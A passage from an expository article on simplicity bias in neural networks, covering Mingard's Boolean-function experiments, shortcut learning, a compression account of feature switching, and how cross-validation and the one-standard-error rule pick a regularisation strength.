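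Even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is so small that each of the simplest functions would appear only about three times in 10^14 draws. Complex functions are so much more numerous that a draw is still far more likely to produce one of them.

Mingard and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 combinations until it got all 64 right, then tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with initial weights at scale 1 had a much lower test error than the one at scale 8. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

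They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each of three targets, with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. At scale 1, the function the network reached most often was typically simpler than the target. At scale 8, the networks typically reached functions more complex than the target. Training error was zero in every case, so it could not reveal either problem.

These networks learned by a form of gradient descent, so it is not obvious that the probabilities for random weights should matter. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting how often trained networks would reach each level of complexity:

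share at complexity K ∝ P(K) × (1 − error at K)^m

P(K) is the total probability of all functions with complexity K under random weights, and m is the number of training examples. The error at K comes from the few functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. A function that is wrong on 5% of all inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting 64 random examples, while one that is wrong on half of all inputs has almost no chance. The formula uses no information about gradient descent, but it predicted the main pattern of the results across targets and training-set sizes.

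The evidence from images is consistent with this but less direct. Mingard and colleagues could not repeat the full prediction for images because there are too many possible functions. Instead, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs. Test error rose as they increased the initial weight scale or the number of layers, both of which weaken the bias in tanh networks. When they made the digit problem more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They use the bias to explain why large networks predict well at all, not why one good design predicts better than another.

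### Adding a cap on complexity

Mingard and colleagues also combined the bias with a hard limit on complexity. They discarded every function above the limit and trained on 100 of the 128 combinations. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. So if a hard limit is the only control on complexity, the best setting depends on the target's complexity, which is unknown in real problems.

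Raising the cap further affected the learners differently. For the learner that picked at random among the functions that fit, test error rose in proportion to the cap, as the noise-free Occam bound does. With 100 examples, each extra unit of complexity roughly doubles the number of allowed functions and adds ln 2 / 100, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the bound on true error, so raising the cap by 30 units adds about 21 points.

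Raising the cap enormously enlarged the class of functions available to the network at scale 1, but its predictions hardly got worse. In 10,000 samples, this network never reached a function with a complexity above about 70, so removing the more complex functions changed almost nothing. The network at scale 8 never reached one below about 70. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for simple functions can replace a hard limit on complexity, at least for simple targets.

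### How strong should the bias be?

The balance at a = 1 can also be expressed in terms of rank. If about 2^K functions are simpler than a given one, its rank is about 2^K. A probability of 2^(−K) is then about 1/rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard found this pattern in randomly initialised networks of several types, including convolutional networks and transformers. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) had reported a similar long tail for the perceptron, a network with a single unit, but Mingard found that the perceptron's probabilities fall more slowly than 1/rank.

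Suppose the probability of each function is proportional to 1/rank^α, so that a larger α means a stronger bias. Mingard proved that when α is below 1, a Bayesian learner keeps making errors on unseen inputs, even if its ranking puts the functions closest to the target first. Let ε be the error and q the fraction of all possible inputs used for training. As the number of inputs grows, the lowest achievable ε solves

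ln(1/ε − 1) = α × ln(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1)

The equation marks the point where having more functions with a slightly higher error no longer makes up for the lower probability of each. If half of all inputs are in the training set, it gives these values:

| Strength of the bias, α | Lowest possible error on unseen inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 |

A bias with α above 1 can cause underfitting. Mingard considers a learner that allows for a certain rate of wrong labels and ranks the functions in random order. If it allows for 10% wrong labels, its training error should be 10%. The error is 10% for any α up to 1 but rises to 25% at α = 2, because the learner then favors functions near the top of its ranking over ones that fit the data better. He also proved that, for any ranking, a bias with α above 1 causes this kind of underfitting on a very large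 number of targets if the learner allows for few enough wrong labels.

These results, which suggest a turning point at α = 1, apply to Bayesian learners in the limit of many inputs. Mingard found that gradient descent with a high learning rate can act like a bias stronger than 1/rank. Good prediction also depends on which functions rank near the top, not just on the strength of the bias. One of his examples follows Zipf's law but uses no information about how the inputs resemble each other, so it is a poor basis for prediction.

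### Weight decay and short formulas

In another part of the thesis, Mingard simplified the network until its weights could be read as a logical formula, such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)". Each weight in the first layer is −1, 0 or 1. A unit with weights 1, −1 and 0 activates when the first input is true and the second is false, whatever the third is. The network outputs "yes" if any unit activates, though a final switch can reverse all its outputs.

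The length of the formula is the number of times inputs appear in it. This equals both the number of non-zero weights in the first layer and the sum of their squares. So in these networks, unlike ordinary ones, weight decay penalises long formulas almost directly. Under Mingard's approximation, weight decay of strength λ multiplies the probability of each function by e^(−λL), where L is the length of its shortest formula.

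In a network with four inputs, random weights already tend to produce functions with short formulas. The constant functions were the most common in 100 million draws, and 631 of the 65,536 possible functions never appeared. But some functions with short formulas were also rare, so formula length is only a rough guide to a function's probability.

Mingard tested weight decay on rules that depend on whether an odd number of the first k inputs are true. The shortest formula for such a rule has length k × 2^(k−1), which is 1 for k = 1, 32 for k = 4 and 448 for k = 7. He trained the networks by making random changes and accepting or rejecting them, because gradient descent does not work with the weights he used. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned the rules up to k = 4, but never did better than chance for k = 6 or 7. Weight decay improved accuracy on new inputs up to k = 4.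 With weight decay, the network learned the exact shortest formula for k = 4 and predicted perfectly.

Weight decay did not enable the networks to learn the longer rules. For k = 7, more training data made the predictions worse. This is probably because changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so the training examples most similar to a new case all have the opposite label. Pruning decision trees failed on the same kind of rule in Schaffer's experiments. A short computer program can compute the rule by counting the true inputs and checking whether the total is odd, but the rule is extremely complex when written as the kind of formula these networks represent.

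The thesis also suggests that if a tanh network starts with large weights, strong weight decay could shrink them during training and restore some of the lost simplicity bias.

### Does simplicity explain good prediction?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. On his account, a learner needs a class of functions flexible enough to represent whatever the data contain, and a soft preference for the simple ones. He shows that other models share the puzzling behaviour of neural networks. A Gaussian process, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs, also fits noisy image labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. A degree-150 polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers can fit pure noise, yet follows structured data smoothly.

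He also points to a case where a soft preference did at least as well as a built-in rule. Convolutional networks are designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Transformers have no such rule, but after training they can do this more consistently than convolutional networks.

Wilson relies on the Occam bound for a formal guarantee, using the model's compressed file size as the code length. The bound depends on the hypothesis the learner returns, not on how many hypotheses the class contains, and it has given useful limits for models with billions of parameters.

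Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical guarantees concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, while this account relies on properties of individual functions, such as a small norm or a short description. They know of no comparable theorem connecting these properties to good prediction. In their view, calling such a property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor. They accept that compression bounds apply to individual models, but only tightly when the models that fit the data are also compressible under a code chosen in advance.

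The two positions differ less than they appear to. The Occam bound covers a trained network that fits the data well and compresses well, but it cannot explain why such a network could fit the data. Mingard and colleagues' experiments show that it matters whether the data can be fit this way, because the bias toward simple functions helped with simple targets but was of little use with very complex ones.

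The bound is also weak when some labels are wrong, which is where interpolation is most surprising. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 yes/no labels are wrong at random. A hypothesis that fits every label has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 4,700 bits. Even the noise-free version of the bound then gives an error limit of at least 32%, although the lowest possible error on equally noisy new labels is 10%. This limit is better than chance, but it cannot explain why a network comes close to 10%.

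### Three ways to justify the assumption

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why a bias towards simple functions should suit the data, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of induction, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Mingard and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that the success of neural networks in science reflects something deep about the structure of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that using this simplicity to explain the success is a separate argument that needs its own support.

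Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Researchers decide what to measure, which categories to use and how to standardise the examples. The image collection CIFAR-10, for example, contains 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten familiar classes. These choices may produce data sets with simple patterns for a network to find, even though nobody puts the patterns in by hand. This explanation seems to fit language models less well, since their developers collect huge amounts of text that other people wrote for other purposes.

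The most modest option is to justify the bias separately for each kind of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that real images have particular statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels and power-law patterns, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Teney and colleagues argue that the usual simplicity bias comes from ReLU units and is close to ideal for classifying images, but not for every task.

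This option has the best support because researchers can measure the regularities in a data set and test whether a network with a different bias does worse on it. It is less general, though, since evidence about images does not show that the same bias suits tables of medical records. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether other kinds of data follow the same power laws, and it isn't clear that they would call the regularities they describe a form of simplicity.

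## When the simplest fit is the wrong one

A network's preference for simple functions can lead to bad predictions in two ways. The true pattern may be more complex than the functions the network readily learns, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments with complex targets. The data may also contain a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in training but not after conditions change. For example, a classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them will probably misclassify a duck on a lawn. Weakening the simplicity bias usually helps when the target is complex, but when there is a shortcut it can help or hurt, depending on which other features the data contain.

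### Learning a different bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether some tasks need a weaker simplicity bias by changing the activation function, the rule that each unit of a network applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The usual choice is ReLU, which earlier work had identified as a major source of the bias.

They described an activation function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. This allows almost any shape, including waves and sudden jumps. Two nested loops search for a good one. The inner loop trains a network from random weights with the activation function fixed. The outer loop measures the network's loss on validation data and adjusts the heights to reduce it. Each round uses new weights and a new split of the data, so the shape has to suit networks in general. The finished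 function can then be used to train ordinary networks. Nothing in the procedure rewards complexity, so if the trained networks become more complex, it is because this helped them predict.

Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of each trained network by its total variation. They picked two training examples with different labels and recorded the network's output at 100 points along the straight line between them. They subtracted the straight line between the first and last outputs, then added up the sizes of the remaining changes from point to point. They averaged this sum over 200 such paths.

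Suppose there are five points, and the output starts at 0 and ends at 1. A steady rise (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) scores zero, as any linear function does. A single jump (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 1.5. An output that jumps up, down and up again (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) scores 3. The score also depends on how far apart the examples are, so we can't use it to compare networks trained on different data sets.

### Where a more complex bias helped

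On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions improved classification very little. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve much like the widely used GeLU. When it started from zero, it found a wave-like shape that worked about as well. ReLU therefore seems close to ideal for classifying images, probably because researchers developed modern networks largely on such tasks.

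The results changed when the same networks had to predict each image's class number, from 0 to 9, as a quantity. Teney and colleagues rounded each prediction to the nearest class:

| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Colour photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% |

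In this version of the task, more complex networks were more accurate, and the learned functions produced more complex networks. In classification, accuracy and complexity were not clearly related.

The class numbers for clothing and photographs are arbitrary, so the output has to jump between unrelated values. Also, if an image seems equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 9, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 5, which is certainly wrong. This helps explain why predicting a number is harder than classifying, but it can't explain the difference between the two columns, because both sets of networks minimised the same loss.

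A function that improves accuracy on one data set can reduce it on another. The function learned on house numbers reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%. But the function learned on clothing raised accuracy on photographs to 23.7%, slightly more than the function learned on photographs did.

Models of tables with mixed columns, such as dates and categories, often need sharp transitions too, because a small change in one column can accompany a large change in the outcome. On 16 such data sets, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many trees. Learned activation functions closed this gap. Networks that learned a separate function for each column were the most accurate of these networks and sometimes beat the trees. Like trees, they drew sharp boundaries along single columns.

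The best level of complexity varied between tables. On some, accuracy peaked at low complexity and ReLU did well, while on others it peaked at much higher complexity and the learned functions brought larger gains. An easier adjustment, replacing ReLU with tanh(αx) and choosing α on validation data, also beat ReLU on almost all the tables. A larger α makes the function steeper, much as larger initial weights did in Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks.

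The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 27, where the count returns to 0 after 26. Networks trained on these tasks often "grok", meaning they fit the training examples early but predict new ones well only after many more steps. With learned activation functions, this delay almost disappeared. On modular addition, the networks learned about ten times faster than with ReLU. Average accuracy across the tasks was 19.9% with ReLU and 61.5% with a single activation function learned on all of them. Some networks with learned functions overfitted when training continued, but ReLU networks that had eventually learned the task did not.

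The activation function learned for modular addition looks like a sine wave. A very short program can compute modular addition, but because its output repeats regularly, it is complex for a network built from ReLUs and fairly simple for one built from waves. The search may therefore have found a different simplicity bias rather than a weaker one. Teney and colleagues caution that complexity is only one dimension of inductive bias. On the house-number images, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even when their total variation was the same.

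The networks were small and plain, with at most four hidden layers. The comparison was slightly unfair to the learned functions because Teney and colleagues had tuned settings such as the learning rate to suit ReLU.

### The same problem in larger models

Forecasting models show a related problem. Chronos and its successor, Chronos-Bolt, are general-purpose models trained on many time series. Chronos reads one value at a time, while Chronos-Bolt usually reads patches of 16 values. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that large patches bias models toward slow, smooth variation. When they tested Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 on a signal that combined a slow wave and a fast one, it did badly on the fast wave.

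This bias suits standard benchmarks, where most of the structure is slow and much of the fast variation is noise. But in chaotic systems, fast variation can determine where the series goes next. Other researchers found that the original Chronos forecast such systems better than Chronos-Bolt, which its developers intended as an improvement. Patch size may explain only part of this difference, because the two models also use different losses. Yu and colleagues found that the kind of loss used for Chronos-Bolt pulls forecasts towards an average.

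Changing the training data can also counteract a simplicity bias. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model to find the examples it was slow to learn, about 38% of the data, and then added extra copies of those examples when training the larger models. Accuracy rose for every model, by up to 18% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 59%). Duplicating random examples made little difference, and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy, so longer training does not explain the gain.

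Gangavarapu and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in simplicity bias. In a simplified attention model, they prove that an optimiser known for good generalisation learns easy and difficult features at more even speeds than gradient descent. Adding copies of slowly learned examples had a similar effect in their simulations. In the real language models, though, any effect of reduced simplicity bias is hard to separate from the ordinary benefit of training on difficult problems.

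### When a shortcut is simpler than the reliable feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of how strongly networks can prefer a simple feature. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always had a 0 above a car, and images in the other always had a 1 above a truck. Either half of the image was enough to identify the class.

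Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on images that paired a digit with a photograph of a vehicle, but they used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random between test images did not change their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable, since a network trained to tell them apart reached 95.4%. The networks trained on the paired images would fail to classify the vehicles if the digits no longer matched them.

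A preference for simplicity can hurt prediction even when test conditions match training conditions. Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which a single threshold on one feature gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicted the label perfectly but required several thresholds. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and reached about 95% test accuracy. With that feature removed, the same networks reached 100%.

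Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had memorised most of the cases where the simple feature failed. They had also missed a pattern that the data supported. The generalisation gap of about five points looks like overfitting, for which the usual remedy is a stronger preference for simplicity. Tuning weight decay, learning rate, batch size and momentum did not solve the problem.

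Teney and colleagues showed that the activation function affects which feature a network uses. They repeated the digit-and-photograph test with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance. An activation function learned for the photographs partly shifted the network's reliance to them, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits. Finding this function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class, so someone had to know which feature to trust.

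### How much data it takes to switch features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict which feature a network will use. They treat it as a learner that minimises a two-part description length. For N training examples, each candidate rule has an expected cost of

model cost + N × excess cost per example

The model length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The excess code length is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when the rule gives the true probabilities.

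Let the shortcut have model cost L₁ and excess cost d₁, and let the reliable feature have L₂ and d₂. The learner is indifferent between them when

L₁ + N × d₁ = L₂ + N × d₂

which gives

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

Suppose the shortcut costs 100 bits, with an excess of 0.30 bits per example, and the reliable feature costs 1,000 bits, with an excess of 0.05. The switch comes at 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples:

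| Examples | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** |

If the labels contain no noise, an excess of 0.30 bits corresponds to a yes/no rule that is right about 95% of the time, and an excess of 0.05 bits to one that is right about 99.4% of the time. A shortcut right 98% of the time would have an excess of about 0.14 bits, which would delay the switch until 10,000 examples. If the shortcut predicted the training labels as well as the reliable feature did, more data of the same kind would never cause a switch. More varied training data can help in that case by making the shortcut fail more often during training.

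On this account, Shah and colleagues' networks might have stopped relying on the 95% feature if they had been trained on more examples. The data were sufficient to learn the complex features in isolation, but may not have been enough to justify switching to them.

### Measuring what a feature costs a network

The formula requires the model's description length in bits. Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied to deep networks.

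A sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first few labels with an untrained network. Both then train identical networks on those labels, and the sender uses its network to encode the next batch, which takes fewer bits if the network has learned something. They repeat this until the receiver has every label. The receiver can then train the final network too, so the message has in effect transmitted the network along with the labels. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length.

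To estimate the cost of the network alone, subtract what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start. Suppose the final network needs 0.1 bits per label:

| Examples | Bits per label | Excess over 0.1 | Excess bits in this block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 101–200 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40 |
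| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The area between the learning curve and its final level gives an estimated model complexity of 250 bits. If the network took four times as many examples to pass through each stage, the estimate would be 1,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

How hard a complex feature is to learn depends on the network and how it is trained. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps partly because a network that has already learned useful structure needs fewer examples to learn such a feature.

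The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same method, describes it as useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports it with a proof that the excess bits are an upper limit on one kind of description length for a network's parameters. That length is measured relative to the weights the training procedure tends to produce, so it still depends on the learner.

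### Testing the prediction on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. The networks had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The images came from two artificial environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red. In the second, the colours were reversed.

In the shortcut test, three-quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. To estimate the complexity of each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled the other features between images and trained networks on increasing amounts of data. They then trained new networks on the original images, where both features were available, and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled colour or shape in the test images.

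The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape at about the predicted sample size. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features in between. When Marty and colleagues made colour a less accurate guide to the label, the switch happened at a smaller sample size, as the formula implies.

Across all their variations of the task, including the watermark test described below, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predicted and observed sample sizes were also close, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because it could occur even if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. This is good evidence that the theory captures the main influences on these networks' choices. Since a feature's complexity is estimated from how quickly a network learns it, the result may have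 more to do with learning speed than with simplicity in any broader sense.

### When more data makes a learner less reliable

A second test had the opposite result. Marty and colleagues split the images evenly between the two environments, so that colour alone no longer predicted the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions from digit shape could be at most 85% accurate. They replaced the last column of each image with a watermark of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own set of 50 watermark patterns.

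A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify which environment an image came from. It could then use the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones, because the colour followed the flipped label. This rule is the most accurate for the training environments, but it fails if new images have unfamiliar patterns or different colour rules.

The networks relied on digit shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Using more patterns delayed the switch because there was more to memorise, and flipping more labels made it happen earlier because shape predicted the labels less accurately.

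We can extend the earlier example in the same way by adding a third rule that uses an unreliable cue, takes 5,000 bits to describe and has an excess of only 0.01 bits per example. The learner uses the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, the reliable feature from there to 4,000/0.04 = 100,000 examples, and the unreliable cue after that. If conditions change so that only the reliable feature still works, a learner trained on 50,000 examples will do better than one trained on a million.

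The same preference for simplicity can therefore hurt or help prediction when conditions change. It kept networks relying on the colour shortcut when the reliable feature was more complex, but kept them from relying on the watermarks when the reliable feature was simpler. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore act as regularisation. This would be hard to use in practice, because the best amount of data depends on which features will stay reliable, and that can't be determined from the training data alone.

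The test was also partly synthetic, because Marty and colleagues designed the colours and watermarks themselves. The theory considers only rules that use separate sets of features, but in real images several features may each predict part of the label and be hard to separate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. The theory's estimates also require training many networks from scratch, which is why the networks in the test were small. The evidence therefore shows that the theory works when someone can list the features in advance, but not that it can predict what a large model will learn from ordinary data.

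### Shortcuts in larger models

Some tests on larger models in 2026 examined how shortcuts change with the amount of data, though they did not measure description length. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models that match images with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models classified cars as urban or country types, with backgrounds and nearby objects that sometimes suggested the wrong answer. The score was the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

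This score had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the amount of training data but only 0.05 with the number of parameters, although larger models were clearly better at ordinary image classification. When only model size changed, larger models scored an average of 4.2 points lower on the worst combination, but the results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses.

The benefit of more data resembles the switch from colour to shape, but it could have other explanations. The training sets also differed in quality, and models trained on carefully filtered data often did better than those trained on similar amounts of unfiltered data. None of the models was trained specifically on the car task, so there was no single switching point to look for.

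More data did not remove a shortcut in video models. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about short clips. They first removed the questions that the original model could consistently answer without the video. They then measured one model's accuracy with and without the video, before and after training:

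| Test questions | Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Video and text | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| Same kind as in training | Text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Different kind | Video and text | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Different kind | Text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

On questions like those in training, the model had learned to use both the video and patterns in the wording. On questions unlike those in training, its accuracy without the video rose by 17 points, but its accuracy with the video did not improve. The text shortcut already appeared after 1,000 training examples and grew as the training set increased to 57,000. All seven models tested showed it, including one with 32 billion parameters.

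This does not contradict the theory, because the wording helped predict the training labels and could be used alongside the video. Training does not push a learner to drop a shortcut that still improves its predictions. However, the figures may exaggerate the problem. Removing the questions that the original model could answer from the text lowered its text-only score, so a model that just guessed differently would also appear to improve. Text-only accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model relies on the text when the video is available.

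Commercial language models also learn accidental patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such behaviour in several models released in 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model, to specific patterns in its published training data. These are examples of shortcut learning, but the study did not test whether the accidental patterns were simpler than the intended ones.

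*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simplicity bias has no known general solution. It proposes blocking training updates in the directions a network already uses most, to make it learn other features, and finds that this works in a difficult test case. Shin and colleagues use a related method for video. They record which directions in its internal activity the network uses when it reads only the text, then prevent training from changing how it responds along those directions. Their models improved almost as much on the training task as they did without this restriction, relied less on the text and did better on different kinds of questions. Researchers using the method don't have to identify the misleading regularities in the wording, but they still have to decide that the text is the part of the input to distrust.

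## How to find the point where more simplicity begins to hurt

The formula for the turning point in ridge regression requires the true coefficients. With real data nobody knows these, so practitioners try several penalty strengths and measure the error of each on held-out data. Suppose a classifier trained on 10,000 examples gives these results:

| λ | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
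| 0.1 | 9.0% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 17.2% | **19.5%** |
| 100 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 1,000 | 25.7% | 26.0% |

In the table, training error rises with each increase in λ. Held-out error falls until λ = 10 and then rises, so the learner overfits at 0.1 and underfits at 1,000. The gap between the two errors doesn't show where held-out error is lowest, since the gap is smallest at λ = 1,000, where the predictions are worst.

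Because the table includes only powers of ten, the true turning point could lie anywhere between about 1 and 100. A finer search would try values such as 3 and 30. If the lowest error comes at one end of the range of values tried, the range is too narrow. This happened with Kobak and colleagues' rat data, where the smallest λ they tried was often the best.

### Cross-validation

A single held-out set takes data away from training, and its verdict depends on which examples happen to land in it. K-fold cross-validation uses each example for both purposes:

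1. Set aside a test set, perhaps a fifth of the data, and leave it alone until the end.
2. Shuffle the remaining examples and divide them into K equal parts, called folds. K is usually 5 or 10.
3. For one value of λ, train on all the folds but one and measure the error on the fold left out. Do this K times, leaving out a different fold each time, and average the K errors.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other λ, with the same folds.
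5. Choose the λ with the lowest average and train on all K folds together.
6. Measure the error of that final hypothesis once on the test set.

Any preparation fitted to the data, such as choosing which predictors to keep, belongs inside step 3. Otherwise the held-out fold has already influenced the hypothesis it is used to test.

The chosen λ may be slightly wrong for the full data, because with five folds each hypothesis in step 3 trains on only 80% of the examples. Training on fewer examples reduces the accuracy of complex hypotheses most, so cross-validation tends to over-penalise them (Yates, Aandahl and colleagues, 2022, *Cross validation for model selection*). In the earlier example of estimating one mean, a parameter is worth including if it exceeds 0.032 with 1,000 observations, or 0.035 with 800. Including a parameter whose true value is 0.033 would therefore improve the final predictions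 but look harmful in cross-validation.

The error curve is usually flat near its minimum, so this rarely raises the error much. Yates and colleagues recommend leaving out one example at a time where computing time allows. With fewer than ten folds, they recommend a correction that compares the hypothesis trained on all the data with the K hypotheses trained on parts of it, which needs no further training.

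### The one-standard-error rule

The lowest average error is only an estimate, and the λ that achieved it may have done so by chance. Leo Breiman and colleagues therefore proposed a rule in 1984 for choosing the size of a decision tree, which is to take the simplest candidate whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error is the standard deviation of the K fold errors divided by √K. If it is 0.8 percentage points for λ = 10, the limit is 19.5 + 0.8 = 20.3%, and the rule gives λ = 100, which has an error of 20.1%. The scikit-learn documentation describes the rule as a common approach.

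The individual folds can show that this is the wrong choice:

| Fold | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 20.2% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Mean | 19.5% | 20.1% | 0.6 |

Most of the variation arises because some folds are harder than others under both penalties. The standard error of 0.8 includes this shared variation, which doesn't affect the difference between the penalties. The differences in the last column have a standard error of only 0.12, so their mean of 0.6 is about five standard errors from zero. The stronger penalty predicts worse in every fold, and the rule underfits by choosing it.

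Yates and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. Here ρ is 0.99, so the adjusted standard error is about 0.07, and the modified rule keeps λ = 10.

Fritsch, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation*, describe a program that looks for resonances, which are energies at which a neutron is especially likely to react with a nucleus. The program starts with far too many resonances, removes them one at a time, and uses five-fold cross-validation to decide how many to keep. Choosing the number with the lowest error tended to keep false resonances. The original one-standard-error rule removed real ones, and this bias grew with the amount of data. On synthetic data, where the true number was known, a rule based on fold-by-fold differences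 came close to it. They chose that rule's threshold because it worked on those data, so other problems may need a different one.

The example with one mean may explain why more data makes the original rule relatively worse. Omitting the parameter adds θ² to the squared error, which has a standard error of about √(2/n). With 1,000 observations, the rule therefore tends to omit any θ below about 0.21, although any θ above 0.032 is worth estimating. With 100,000 observations, these thresholds fall to 0.067 and 0.0032, so the rule's threshold goes from about 7 to 21 times too high.

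*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (Chen and Yang, 2021) tested the original rule in simulations with ridge regression and the lasso. The estimated standard error was often 50% to 100% too high or too low. The rule was usually better than the lowest-error λ at identifying which predictors mattered when few did, but it often predicted worse. On two real data sets, the lowest-error λ predicted better in 52% to 59% of random splits, and the difference in prediction was small. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), following the rule was like tuning the lasso with about 23% of the training data.

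Fold-by-fold differences have a weakness too, because the folds share most of their training data and so their errors are not independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, cite a proof that a single round of cross-validation can't give an unbiased standard error. The "five standard errors" above is therefore a strong hint rather than a precise probability. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses such differences only to decide whether one model is preferable at all. When tuning a penalty, it takes the value with the best score, because there was no prior reason to prefer a stronger penalty to a weaker one. That seems right whenever prediction is the only aim.

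### Is it really underfitting?

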